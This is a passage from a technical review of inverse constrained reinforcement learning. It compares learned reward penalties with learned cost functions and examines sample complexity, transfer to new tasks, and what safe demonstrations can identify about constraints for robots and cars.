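Hugessen and colleagues tested a basic and a full version. The basic version clips the penalty to between 0 and 20, so that it can only discourage behaviour. They acknowledge that clipping breaks the theorem's condition, but they rescale the rewards so that the penalties needed should fit within the range. The full version replaces clipping with a term that pushes the penalty towards zero on the expert's steps and lets it grow freely elsewhere. It also estimates future reward and future penalty with separate networks, and periodically resets the last layer of the future-penalty network, because a network trained on the uninformative penalties from early in training can be slow to adapt later.

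The tests used the five robots from the 2022 benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Each method had five training runs per robot, with different random seeds and five million simulator steps per run. The two baselines, ICRL and an older reward correction, also came from the benchmark. Hugessen and colleagues measured the violation rate, which is the percentage of test episodes with at least one violation, and the feasible reward, which is the reward earned before the first violation. They combined results from all five robots into four summary statistics, including the mean and median, with 95% confidence intervals.

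| Comparison | Feasible reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version and ICRL | Generally higher, not always significantly | Significantly lower on three of four statistics |
| Full version and ICRL | Significantly higher on all four | Significantly lower on three of four |
| Basic version and older correction | No significant difference | Generally lower |
| Full version and older correction | Significantly higher except on the median | Significantly lower except on the median |

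The four statistics summarise the same 25 runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four separate experiments would be. The results for individual robots were also less clear. On three of the five robots, at least one version of the simpler method earned significantly more feasible reward than ICRL, at a similar violation rate. On the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped for both measures.

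The benchmark found that ICRL copes better with unsafe demonstrations than reward corrections do, which had been one reason to prefer it. Hugessen and colleagues repeated that test on the HalfCheetah robot, with 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories unsafe. The older reward correction earned no feasible reward. The full version earned more than ICRL on all three datasets, but the difference was significant only at 20%. Both had violation rates near zero. On this robot, ICRL therefore had an advantage over the older correction but not over the full version.

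The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. The new method trained its policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience, while the baselines used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from fresh experience, so the policy optimiser may account for part of the difference in results. Hugessen and colleagues tried to rule this out by running ICRL with SAC. They tested six combinations of learning rates for three million steps each, and none worked consistently across the robots. This could mean that the three-level problem is harder to tune, or that their version lacked a necessary component. Kim, Swamy and colleagues had made a similar algorithm work with SAC, but with extra components, such as periods of directly imitating the expert.

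Most of the gain from the basic to the full version came from the term that replaced clipping. Separate networks and resets added little, and neither helped alone. A cleaner experiment would give both methods the same optimiser and improvements, and vary only whether there is a multiplier. The comparison also omitted VICRL, which had been safer than ICRL on most of these robots. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning can compete with ICRL, but not that it is better in every case.

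### How much data each approach needs

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare learning a reward correction with learning a cost function, in theory, in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward correction is a term $\Delta r$ that makes the expert's policy optimal when added to the known reward. Since many corrections fit the same expert, they ask how many samples a learner needs to estimate the whole set, and ask the same about cost functions. The learner can query any state and action, and each query returns a next state and the expert's choice of action.

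With $S$ states, $A$ actions, a maximum reward of $R_{\max}$ and a target accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the following numbers of samples are enough, apart from logarithmic factors:

$$\text{Reward correction: } \frac{4\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{ICRL: } \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\, SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}$$

Ignoring constants, the bound for reward correction is lower by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. This factor is 100 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The constants matter too, because $\sigma$ depends on the smallest nonzero difference in value between the expert's behaviour and an alternative action. When that difference is small, halving it roughly quadruples the ICRL bound.

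Constraint learning needs the extra samples to determine whether an action that the expert declined would have earned her more reward. This requires estimating long-term reward, and the errors in such estimates grow as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A reward correction doesn't need to determine this, because it only has to make the declined action no better than the expert's, whatever her reason for declining it.

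Both formulas are upper bounds. They give a number of samples that is enough, but a learner may need fewer, so the real gap may be much smaller than 10,000. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the ICRL analysis, leaves lower bounds to future work. For ordinary reward inference with a fixed time limit, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. Without a similar result for constraint inference, the size of the real gap is unknown. The two bounds also measure accuracy differently, and an error of $\varepsilon$ in a penalty may not affect behaviour as much as an error of $\varepsilon$ in a cost function, or may affect it more.

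Research on the easier problem, in which the constraint is known and the learner only has to find a good policy, suggests that the answer depends on how strict the constraint is. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm that needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples for tasks of length $H$ if violations of up to $\varepsilon$ are acceptable, which matches the lower bound for learning with no constraint. If the policy must satisfy the constraint exactly, the algorithm's bound rises to $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ is the margin by which the safest policy satisfies it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves a lower bound showing that the strict version unavoidably needs some of these extra samples. The learner has to estimate the policy's cost more precisely to be sure that it is within the limit.

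The experiments by Yue and colleagues are consistent with the direction their theory predicts. On four 7-by-7 grids, reward correction converged in fewer rounds than ICRL. It also reached zero violations sooner on HalfCheetah, in a test with three random seeds. The grids used $\gamma = 0.7$, for which the factor is only about 11, so they provide little evidence about whether the gap is anywhere near 10,000 in longer tasks. These comparisons used the original environment, and the learned corrections became unsafe when the researchers changed the rewards and dynamics.

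### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty can do the work of a hard constraint in any task if it is large enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calculates the necessary size for a deterministic environment in which an agent in a safe state can always stay safe. Suppose an unsafe action leads to failure within $H$ steps, after which the agent receives $-C$ at every step forever. Before failing, it can earn at most $r_{\max}$ per step. An agent that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}$ per step forever. Comparing the two totals shows that the safe choice is always better if

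$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 0.11 is enough if failure follows within 10 steps. The penalty must exceed 1.7 for 100 steps and 151 for 500, because discounting makes a distant failure count for less.

A designer could choose a very large penalty as a precaution, but this slows learning. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) therefore look for the smallest penalty that makes the agent minimise its chance of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the task's rewards. The size of this penalty depends on how reliably the agent can control where it goes and how long it can take to cross the environment. Their algorithm estimates the penalty while the agent learns the task.

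These results support the claim that a separate constraint is unnecessary, but they depend on the agent being able to tell which states are unsafe. A penalty learned from demonstrations doesn't come with that information. It only has to be large enough to explain the expert's choices in her own task, and another task may require a much larger penalty.

### Practical advantages

Learning a penalty is simpler to implement. Hugessen and colleagues tuned only one setting for each robot, the penalty's learning rate, and tried two values, whereas earlier ICRL methods had many settings that differed between environments. Zhang and colleagues, who favour learning constraints, also criticise ICRL for needing heavy computation and large amounts of data.

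Researchers have also studied inverse reinforcement learning for longer than constraint inference, which could borrow its tools. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) breaks the problem into standard steps. A classifier learns which action the expert is likely to take in each state, and regression then estimates the long-term values used to calculate a reward. Any off-the-shelf classifier or regression method will work, and the error in the result is bounded in terms of the error in each step. The method still needs a rule for choosing among the many rewards that fit, such as fixing the reward of one reference action in every state.

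Without a multiplier, the policy still enters forbidden states during training, as it does in ICRL. Methods that learn offline, from a fixed dataset, would be especially useful for safety because they could avoid this. Hugessen and colleagues suggest adapting offline inverse reinforcement learning for this purpose but leave that to future work.

Another argument for learning a reward function is that reward learning has ways of allowing for experts' mistakes, which can mislead a constraint learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method. It takes several demonstrators and a limit on how far each one falls short of the best possible return. Each demonstrator rules out every reward under which she would fall short by more than her limit, and the method keeps the rewards that no demonstrator rules out. Adding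 a demonstrator can only shrink this set. If the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough, the remaining rewards can identify the best policy even though no demonstrator came close to it. In some cases, the standard maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error that this method avoids.

However, a limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that estimating the set of possible rewards from an optimal expert and several worse ones is statistically harder than estimating it from the optimal expert alone. A limit on the total score also does not distinguish unsafe behavior from other kinds of poor performance. A driver whose total score is 5% below the best may have been slow or reckless.

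The argument for rewards is strongest where safety is a matter of degree. If a car must keep at least 20 metres from the car in front, 19 metres is a violation, but 21 metres counts as just as safe as 40. A penalty that grows steadily as the gap closes describes the danger better. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* describes how a weighted sum can combine the separate objectives of travel time and safety into one reward, with different weights for different drivers. However, a weighted sum also allows a large enough saving in time to justify almost any risk. The same paper warns that a single reward that accounts for everything an expert does can become complicated and sensitive to small changes.

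## Whether a learned penalty stays safe in a new task

The evidence for learned penalties so far comes from the expert's own task, where a penalty only has to reproduce the expert's behavior. A new task may give a higher reward for breaking the rule. Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty learned in one task may be the wrong size in another, and that for some constraints no reward function is reliable even in the original task.

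### Constraints that no reward function can replace

Suppose an agent chooses between a risky action with a reward of 2 and a careful action with a reward of 1, and may take the risky one at most half the time. The best policy within this limit is to choose by tossing a fair coin, which gives an average reward of 1.5. Any reward function that makes this policy optimal without the limit must reward both actions equally, because otherwise always taking the action with the higher reward would be better. But if the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including one that always takes the risky action and breaks the limit.

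Szepesvári's two-state example ended in a similar tie, but only for one way of merging reward and cost. Lindner and colleagues' proof covers every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return. In their version, the agent may take each of the two actions at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to choose each with probability one half. An algorithm that returns a deterministic policy will therefore return an unsafe one.

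The argument assumes that the agent maximises only its reward. An agent that also gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, as in maximum-entropy methods, would choose each action half the time when the rewards are equal, which respects the limit. This depends on the rewards staying equal. If the risky action's reward were one unit higher, the agent would take it 73% of the time under the usual exponential formula.

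Lindner and colleagues also show that sometimes no single penalty works for every task, even if the learner knows the reward for each one. For example, suppose the limit stays the same, but in a new task the risky action gives a reward of 4 and the careful one still gives 1. The coin toss is again the best safe policy. It is optimal only if the penalty on the risky action is exactly 1 in the original task and exactly 3 in the new one, so no penalty works for both. With a penalty of 1, the agent would always take the risky action in the new task. With a penalty of 3, it would never take the risky action in the original task, which is safe but earns less reward than the coin toss.

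A single cost function works for both tasks. In both, the risky action has a cost of 1 and the limit is one half. Only the Lagrange multiplier changes, from 1 to 3. A penalty is the product of the cost and the multiplier, so it includes a multiplier that is right for only one task.

Hard constraints avoid both problems. If the rule bans the risky action, any penalty above 3 makes the careful action the only optimal choice in both tasks. But a learner trained only on the original task can infer just that the penalty must be at least 1.

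These propositions are about optimal policies, but a reward function also has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces. In a CMDP, every policy that meets the limit should rank above every policy that doesn't. Policies that meet the limit are ranked by reward, and the others by how far they exceed the limit. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single reward function can reproduce this ranking only in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit.

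Their proof shows that if any reward function reproduces the ranking, a weighted sum of the original reward and cost does too. Three policies are enough to show why a weighted sum usually fails. Suppose the cost limit is 10:

| Policy | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 4 |
| Borderline | 10 | 5 |
| Reckless | 11 | 9 |

The borderline policy should rank highest, since it earns the most reward within the limit. It ranks above the cautious policy only if a unit of cost weighs less than 0.5 units of reward, and above the reckless policy only if a unit of cost weighs more than 4 units of reward.

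Skalse and Abate point out that the result depends on requiring the reward to match the whole ranking of policies. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, it can do so for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. But it can't make a random mixture, such as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often, the only optimal policy.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that even among deterministic policies, a reward can't always separate the acceptable ones from the rest. In one of its examples, adapted here, a robot passes through two rooms and can check for people in each. Skipping one check is acceptable, but skipping both is not. A reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good can't favour checking in either room, so it makes skipping both just as good. A bonus for each check would rank skipping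 both last, but it would also rank skipping one check below making both. The paper provides an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

Most experiments on constraint inference use a simpler kind of rule, which forbids certain states outright. A large enough penalty can enforce such a rule, so safety in a new task depends on whether the learned penalty is large enough for that task.

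### When breaking the rule pays more

Yue and colleagues illustrate the problem with two paths, one of which passes through a forbidden state. The expert takes the safe path. A penalty of 1.5 on the forbidden state explains her choice, but it fails when the rewards change slightly:

| | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Old task, reward | 2 | 1 |
| Old task, after the penalty | 0.5 | 1 |
| New task, reward | 2.5 | 0.5 |
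| New task, after the penalty | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The penalty has to exceed the extra reward on the unsafe path, which is 1 in the old task and 2 in the new one. The expert's behaviour shows only that the penalty is at least 1. A learner that happened to choose a penalty of 5 would be safe in the new task but not in one where the unsafe path gave 6 more reward, while a ban on the forbidden state works in all three tasks.

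Yue and colleagues also work through a version on a 2-by-5 grid, where the reward for reaching the goal is 10 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.7. At the point where the routes separate, the straight route through the forbidden cell is worth 4.9 and the detour 2.4. A penalty of 3 reduces the straight route to 1.9, so the agent takes the detour. They then raise the goal's reward to 20 and make moves in four cells unreliable. The straight route is now worth 6.8 after the penalty and the detour 4.0, so the agent goes through the forbidden cell.

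The higher reward alone would have been enough, since the detour would be worth 4.8 with reliable moves. Doubling every reward halves the relative weight of a penalty, but it doesn't weaken a ban or change what an unconstrained agent does. Even a change of units, such as from euros to cents, could make a learned penalty unsafe if nobody converted the penalty too.

In the old task, with the penalty included, the expert's action is worth more than the unsafe one by some margin. According to the accompanying theorem, the penalty fails if the new task raises the unsafe action's value enough to exceed that of every alternative. On the grid, the margin was 0.5, and the straight route gained 4.9 while the detour gained 1.6, a difference of 3.3 that exceeded the margin.

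Whether the agent's new choice is a mistake depends on why the expert driver avoided the short road. If she disliked it by 1.5 units, she would take it for a gain of 2, and a ban would misrepresent her preferences. If the road was closed, she would avoid it whatever the gain. Trips on which she had more to gain could help distinguish the two explanations. If the penalty needed to explain her behaviour keeps growing with the potential gain, she is probably obeying a constraint.

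Researchers have made more progress on transferring a whole reward function to new dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations from an expert in environments that respond differently to the same actions. The method cycles through the available environments to get a reliable first estimate of the reward, then chooses the ones that will most reduce its uncertainty. The paper proves a bound on the amount of data needed for the learned reward to transfer to any dynamics. This helps an agent that has the same goal as the expert. An agent with a different task needs only the expert's safety limits and must combine them with a different reward, so it still has to find the right size for the penalty.

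### What a learned cost function guarantees

For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues offer a lemma in favour of ICRL. It covers actions that would earn more reward than the expert's but break the rule, in both the old task and the new one. They argue that ICRL must assign these actions a positive cost, because otherwise the expert would have taken them. A hard constraint rules out any action with a positive cost, whatever its reward, so the agent avoids these actions in the new task as well.

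The lemma applies only to these shared temptations and assumes that at least one exists. It does not cover, for example, a closed road that leads nowhere near the driver's office. If a later task makes that road useful, neither a learned penalty nor a learned constraint can be relied on to keep a car off it.

The proof also has a gap, because the definition requires ICRL to penalize some part of the tempting route, but not necessarily the forbidden part. Suppose the short road passes the school and then crosses a bridge. A ban on the bridge would explain the driver's detour just as well as a ban on the stretch past the school. A car that learned only the bridge ban would drive past the school if its next passenger wanted to get out just before the bridge.

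With a soft constraint, an action can have a positive cost and still be allowed, so the size of the cost matters. In an example from Yue and colleagues, entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and a learned cost of 0.85, and the limit is 0.8, ignoring discounting. Both costs exceed the limit, so the route through that cell is forbidden. But if the move into the cell later succeeds only 90% of the time, the expected learned cost falls to 0.765, which is within the limit even though the expected true cost, 0.9, still exceeds it. Hard constraints can also fail under new dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains that they often cover states from which failure is unavoidable, and those states depend on how the system moves.

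In a poster about the same work, Yue and colleagues say that, for soft constraints, changes in either rewards or dynamics affect a penalty, but only changes in dynamics affect a cost function. This is slightly too favourable to cost functions, because a new reward can also send the agent to states where the learned cost is less accurate. Their guarantee for soft constraints therefore assumes that the dynamics stay the same and that the expert's old policy is still optimal in the new task, which leaves little room for the task to change.

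A constraint that forbade everything the expert didn't do would usually be safe, but often useless. Yue and colleagues therefore also bound how far results with the learned cost function can fall short of the best possible in a new environment. The bound is small if the dynamics are similar and the learned cost already works well with the new reward under the old dynamics. The second condition assumes much of what a designer would want to find out about a new task. The bound also contains constants that grow exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it is of little use for long tasks.

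### Experiments with new rewards and dynamics

Yue and colleagues tested both methods on four 7-by-7 grids. During learning, the goal was worth 1 and the agent had a 5% chance of making a random move. In the new tasks, the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15, and the chance of a random move was 10%. Agents given the transferred penalties entered forbidden cells, while those given the transferred cost functions learned to stay out and earned about as much as the expert. The averages are over only three random seeds, but the choice of tasks is a larger problem, because a penalty fitted to the old reward is very likely to fail when the goal is worth 15 times as much. The result therefore mostly illustrates the theorem.

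A smaller test with a soft constraint is more informative because it changed only the reward. On one grid, the goal's value rose from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The penalty was safe up to 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6 onwards, while the cost function was safe throughout.

The new task for the simulated HalfCheetah robot had 10% higher rewards and noisy observations. The penalty no longer prevented violations, and the cost function transferred better. It isn't clear whether the higher rewards or the noise caused the failure. The penalty also came from the basic version of Hugessen and colleagues' method, which clips the penalty, rather than the full version, which had performed better in their tests.

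Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL, which keeps an agent within mixtures of demonstrated safe behaviour, with three ways of learning a penalty:

- Fit a separate reward to each demonstrator and average them.
- Split each demonstrator's reward into a personal part and a shared penalty, and learn both.
- Take each demonstrator's reward as known and learn only the shared penalty.

In each case, they added the result to the reward for the new task without rescaling it.

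Their first experiment used 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited amount. They ran it with 100 random seeds in three settings: the task stayed the same, the goals moved, or the agent's moves, 20% of which had been random during learning, became fully reliable. CoCoRL was safe in every setting, and its return approached the best safe return as demonstrations were added. The penalties caused violations in every setting, even the original task. The version that knew the demonstrators' rewards earned a high return but was still unsafe. In a more detailed analysis of the original task, the other two penalties became safe with enough demonstrations but earned less than the best safe policy.

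CoCoRL's success with new goals is less impressive given that an idealised imitator in the same comparison performed exactly as well until the dynamics changed. The imitator then became unsafe. It stores every demonstrator's policy and uses the one with the highest reward in the new task. When rewards are weighted sums of the measurements, the best policy in a convex hull is at one of its corners, and every corner is a demonstration. So with the dynamics unchanged, CoCoRL could do no better on these grids than copy the most suitable demonstrator.

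The driving simulation, in which the new task was to go straight, is a harder test. The constraints limited speeding and following too closely to 20% of steps each, and driving off the road to 10%. Over five random seeds, CoCoRL was safe and earned high returns once it had about 200 demonstrations. The imitator did poorly because none of its demonstrations showed a car going straight.

Policies trained with the learned penalties earned decent returns but were often unsafe. The penalties usually prevented crashes, which also lower the reward, but not speeding or tailgating, which can raise it. Violations became much more frequent in the new task, and Lindner and colleagues think this was because the penalty was no longer the right size. In another test, aggressive drivers replaced the cautious surrounding traffic, and CoCoRL was again safe.

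Some of CoCoRL's safety came from a default controller that stopped the car before the junction and earned no reward. The car used this controller when the optimiser failed to find a policy inside the hull, which sometimes happened when the hull was small. The fallback doesn't account for the whole result, because every policy the optimiser did find in the hull was truly safe. The cars that used penalties had no fallback, and it would be hard to give them one. A program can detect that it has failed to satisfy a constraint, but a penalised reward always has some best available policy, and that policy's score doesn't show whether it is safe.

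Learning the penalties also took longer in this simulation. An experiment took about 20 hours with inverse reinforcement learning and about 5 with CoCoRL, because inverse reinforcement learning repeatedly trains policies while it learns the penalty.

### Moving the penalty as a constraint

In all of these experiments, the researchers added the old penalty to the new reward. Hugessen and colleagues recommend using the learned function as a constraint instead, with a new Lagrange multiplier, and say that this loses nothing compared with ICRL.

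This works in the example with two paths. The unsafe path carries a penalty of 1.5 and the safe path carries none. If the designer requires the total penalty to be zero, only the safe path is left, whether the unsafe path's reward is 2.5 or 250. An algorithm that adjusts the multiplier would raise it above 4/3, at which point the penalty outweighs the extra reward of 2.

It also resolves the objection about shared penalties. In the coin-toss example, the expert takes the risky action half the time, so with a penalty of 1 her average penalty is 0.5. If 0.5 becomes the limit, the same penalty function works, with a multiplier of 3, in the task where the risky action gives a reward of 4.

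A new multiplier doesn't remove the tie, though. At a multiplier of 3, both actions are worth 1, so an agent that only maximises the penalised reward could still take the risky action every time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example in which no weighted combination of rewards produces the right policy. Its method includes the multiplier in the agent's state and keeps updating it as the agent acts. In the coin-toss example, the multiplier would rise above 3 after too many risky actions, which would make the agent avoid them, and fall again when the agent was below the limit. Over time, the agent would take the risky action about half the time.

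In their reply, Hugessen and colleagues concede that the new task needs a constraint. The agent must respect a threshold there, usually by adjusting a multiplier, so their simplification saves work only during learning from the expert. They can therefore claim only that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can produce a good cost function. Supporters of constraint learning could accept that claim if the cost function is as good as ICRL's.

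There is reason to doubt that a learned penalty will stay safe in a new task. Rescaling changes the penalty by the same factor everywhere, so it can't correct a penalty in the wrong place. A reward correction must make every action the expert declined no better than her own, but it may also penalise harmless actions. A stray penalty of 0.01 on a quiet side street hardly matters as part of a reward, but a hard constraint with a limit of zero would forbid the street altogether. The full version of the method pushes the penalty towards zero on the expert's own steps but not elsewhere. A small tolerance would allow the street again, but someone would have to choose the tolerance, and too large a value would allow real violations.

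ICRL should have less of this problem in theory. Under Yue and colleagues' definition, an action can have a higher long-term cost than the expert's only if it would have earned her more reward. In practice, though, ICRL's neural networks also tend to forbid unfamiliar states. The best evidence of a difference is still the test by Anwar and colleagues, in which a constraint learned on the Ant robot transferred well while a reward correction ruled out too much. But they used the correction as a penalty, so the test doesn't show whether it would have worked as a constraint.

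Hugessen and colleagues ran no transfer experiments. A fair test would train ICRL and the penalty method on the same demonstrations with the same policy optimiser, then use both learned functions as constraints in new tasks. Each would get a new multiplier, and the same rule would set both thresholds. Another agent would use the penalty unchanged, to check that the new tasks are hard enough to cause the failures seen so far. The new tasks should first change only the rewards, in small steps, and then only the dynamics. ICRL's more complicated training would be justified if the function learned as a penalty allowed more violations or blocked more of the new task. There would be little reason to use it if both constraints gave equally safe and rewarding policies.

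## What safe demonstrations can and cannot identify

Whether a learner produces a penalty or a constraint, it can only use what the demonstrations contain. For example, a driver may have different reasons for never using three roads on her way to work. The first is quicker than her usual road but closed in the morning. The second is exactly as quick as her usual road, but she has never tried it. The third would make her late. Her recorded trips show that she uses none of these roads, but not why. The trips would also be the same if the third road were closed.

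If we know the driver's reward, we can infer that the first road is closed, because the driver took a slower route to avoid it, but we cannot tell whether the other two are closed.

Demonstrations of varied tasks can settle whether drivers avoid a road only because they have no reason to use it, since a driver whose office is on that road does have a reason. Kim and colleagues similarly recovered the walls of a maze from demonstrations by experts with different goals.

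A labelled failure identifies a constraint without a reward function or any assumption about the demonstrator's skill. If police stop a driver for using a road, we learn that the road is closed, whether or not the driver had a good reason to be there. But someone has to violate the constraint before the failure can be labelled.

### The costs that fit the behaviour

One way to deal with this ambiguity is to describe every cost function that fits the demonstrations instead of choosing one. A cost function is feasible if the expert's policy would be optimal under it, given the known reward and the limit on cost, and the feasible cost set contains all such functions. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) traces the idea of a feasible set to Ng and Russell's original paper on inverse reinforcement learning, which used it implicitly for rewards.

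*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* works out which cost functions belong to the set. It uses the advantage $A(s,a)$, which is the extra reward the expert would get by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then returning to her usual policy. For a hard constraint, a feasible cost function has to meet three conditions:

- An action that the expert sometimes takes has a long-term cost of zero.
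- An action that she never takes, and that has a positive advantage, has a long-term cost above zero.
- An action that she never takes, and that has a zero or negative advantage, has a long-term cost of zero.

Suppose the usual road has a value of 9 and the closed road has a value of 10. Turning into the closed road has an advantage of 1, so that turn must have a positive cost, which can be of any size.

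The third condition does not come from the demonstrations. The driver's trips are just as consistent with a cost on the road that would make her late. The paper excludes that cost by definition, because it keeps only the cost functions that penalise as few actions as possible. An action therefore counts as allowed until an expert gives up reward to avoid it, which may send a car down a closed road. CoCoRL, the method of Lindner and colleagues, instead rejects any behaviour that isn't a mixture of what demonstrators did, which may keep a car off an open road. Both rules are conventions for filling a gap in the evidence.

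The paper is also inconsistent about routes that are exactly as rewarding as the expert's. It says informally that any such route away from her path must break the constraint, but its third condition allows the route to be safe. The condition makes more sense, since a driver with two equally quick roads may stick to one. The informal version would be right only for an expert who varied her route whenever the options were equally good.

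A learner with a fixed dataset may also have no data about some states. For rewards, *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces* (2024) describes a solution that estimates two sets, one inside the feasible set and one that contains it. Rewards in the inner set fit the expert's behavior, rewards outside the outer set do not, and the data are not enough to classify the rest.

### Failure and inevitable failure

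Even when demonstrations reveal a constraint, it may differ from the one the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, by Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, uses the example of someone driving through a forest who must not hit a tree. The failure set contains the states in which the car has already hit one. The backward reachable tube also contains the states from which a collision is inevitable, which a control barrier function has to exclude too.

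Qadri and colleagues first prove a lemma that an expert who avoids only the failure set behaves exactly like one who avoids the whole tube:

1. Take any policy that never enters the failure set.
2. It can never enter the tube either, because from there it would eventually reach the failure set.
3. It therefore obeys the stricter rule too.
4. Conversely, any policy that avoids the tube avoids the failure set, which is part of the tube.
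5. The two rules allow the same policies, so the same policies are best, whatever the reward.

Safe demonstrations therefore cannot show which of the two rules the driver follows. They also cannot rule out any set in between, such as the trees plus half of the hopeless states, so the learning method determines which of these sets is learned. Methods based on optimality conditions can often prove only that the outer layer of an obstacle is unsafe, whereas the learner here may mark much more than the obstacle as unsafe.

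Step 2 requires that failure from inside the tube is certain. The tube's formal definition is slightly broader, since it includes every state from which the driver could not guarantee her safety against the worst possible wind or skid. She may pass through such a state unharmed if conditions are favorable, and the lemma doesn't cover that case.

A theorem then says which set the learner recovers. It analyses a simplified version of the game that Kim and colleagues proposed, with a single round. The learner trains a policy with no constraint, then trains a classifier to tell the states that this policy visits from the states that the expert visits. The classifier's output is infinite exactly where the policy goes and the expert never does, and the theorem says that these states make up the tube. It assumes that:

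- the expert and the learner both maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, and both do so perfectly;
- the learned constraint can be any function of the state;
- the classifier is the best possible one, which in effect requires unlimited data.

The theorem depends mostly on the bonus for acting unpredictably. An expert who acts unpredictably enough will eventually visit every state she can safely reach, so any state she never visits must be in the tube. This assumption removes the problem of the three roads, because she would eventually try every safe road, even one that was unneeded or unprofitable. Real drivers leave most safe roads unused, so the theorem is best read as an upper limit on what this kind of constraint inference could achieve.

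In the experiments, a simulated car had to get past a round obstacle with a radius of 1. Its normal forward speed was 0.6, and disturbances of up to 0.6 could push it in either direction. The speed and turning controls ranged from −1.5 to 1.5 in an agile version of the car and from −0.7 to 0.7 in a less agile one. For each version, Qadri and colleagues collected about 150 demonstrations with different starts and goals from a trained agent that knew where the obstacle was. They then ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on each dataset. To check the results, they gave the obstacle's position to a separate program, which computed the true tube on a grid of eight million points.

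For the agile car, the tube was hardly larger than the obstacle. For the less agile car, both the tube and the learned constraint were clearly larger than the obstacle. The learned constraint did not match the tube exactly for either car, which Qadri and colleagues attribute to parts of the map that the demonstrations hardly covered. The test was small, with one obstacle and a three-dimensional state, but it supports the theory even without the perfect learner that the theory assumes. The distinction had attracted little attention, perhaps because most earlier experiments used agile robots, for which the two sets are nearly identical.

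### A constraint learned on dry roads

The failure set depends only on where the trees are, but the tube also depends on the car. A car travelling at speed $v$ with braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 20 metres per second on a dry road, with braking of 8 m/s², that is

$$\frac{20^2}{2\times 8} = 25 \text{ metres.}$$

Ignoring reaction time, a constraint learned from careful drivers on dry roads would allow a car at this speed to get as close as 25 metres to a stationary obstacle before braking. On a wet road, deceleration might fall to 4 m/s², which doubles the braking distance to 50 metres. A car that began to brake at the 25-metre limit would then hit the obstacle at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h.

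The harm this does depends on how the designer uses the constraint. It is most dangerous when used to check the car's present state, because the warning comes too late. A policy trained afresh on wet roads could learn to slow down earlier, because at 20 metres per second a car closer than 50 metres will end up inside the dry-road limit however hard it brakes. But the policy would learn this by getting too close. Qadri and colleagues warn that a less agile robot given an agile robot's constraint is likely to enter unsafe regions while it explores.

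The opposite transfer is safe but overly cautious. A car using a constraint learned on wet roads would keep 50 metres away on a dry road, where 25 would be enough.

Learning the tube helps a car with the same brakes as the expert's. If the constraint forbids only the collision, a car that gets too close receives no penalty until it crashes, and the learner has to work out which earlier decision caused the crash. A constraint based on the tube penalizes that decision directly. Because this immediately rules out approaches that make a crash unavoidable, Qadri and colleagues expect the search for a good policy to need fewer samples, although they did not measure this. They also point out that many methods for designing safe controllers start by computing a tube, which is normally difficult and requires a known failure set. Constraint inference can approximate a tube from demonstrations alone.

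Qadri and colleagues suggest two ways to make a learned constraint less dependent on the vehicle, but leave both to future work. One is to express the constraint in features that mean the same thing for every vehicle. For example, "the gap left after the car has stopped must be above zero" is correct on both wet and dry roads, though the car then has to predict its own braking. The other is to learn a separate constraint from each of several vehicles and forbid only the states that all of the constraints forbid. In the braking example, the limit is 50 metres on a wet road and 25 metres on a dry one, so this method would return 25 metres. That is still the tube of the car with the better grip. The limit would approach the obstacle itself only if one of the vehicles could stop almost instantly.

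### When the constraint is known and the reward is not

The same difficulty arises when the constraints are known and the reward has to be inferred. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study this case in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

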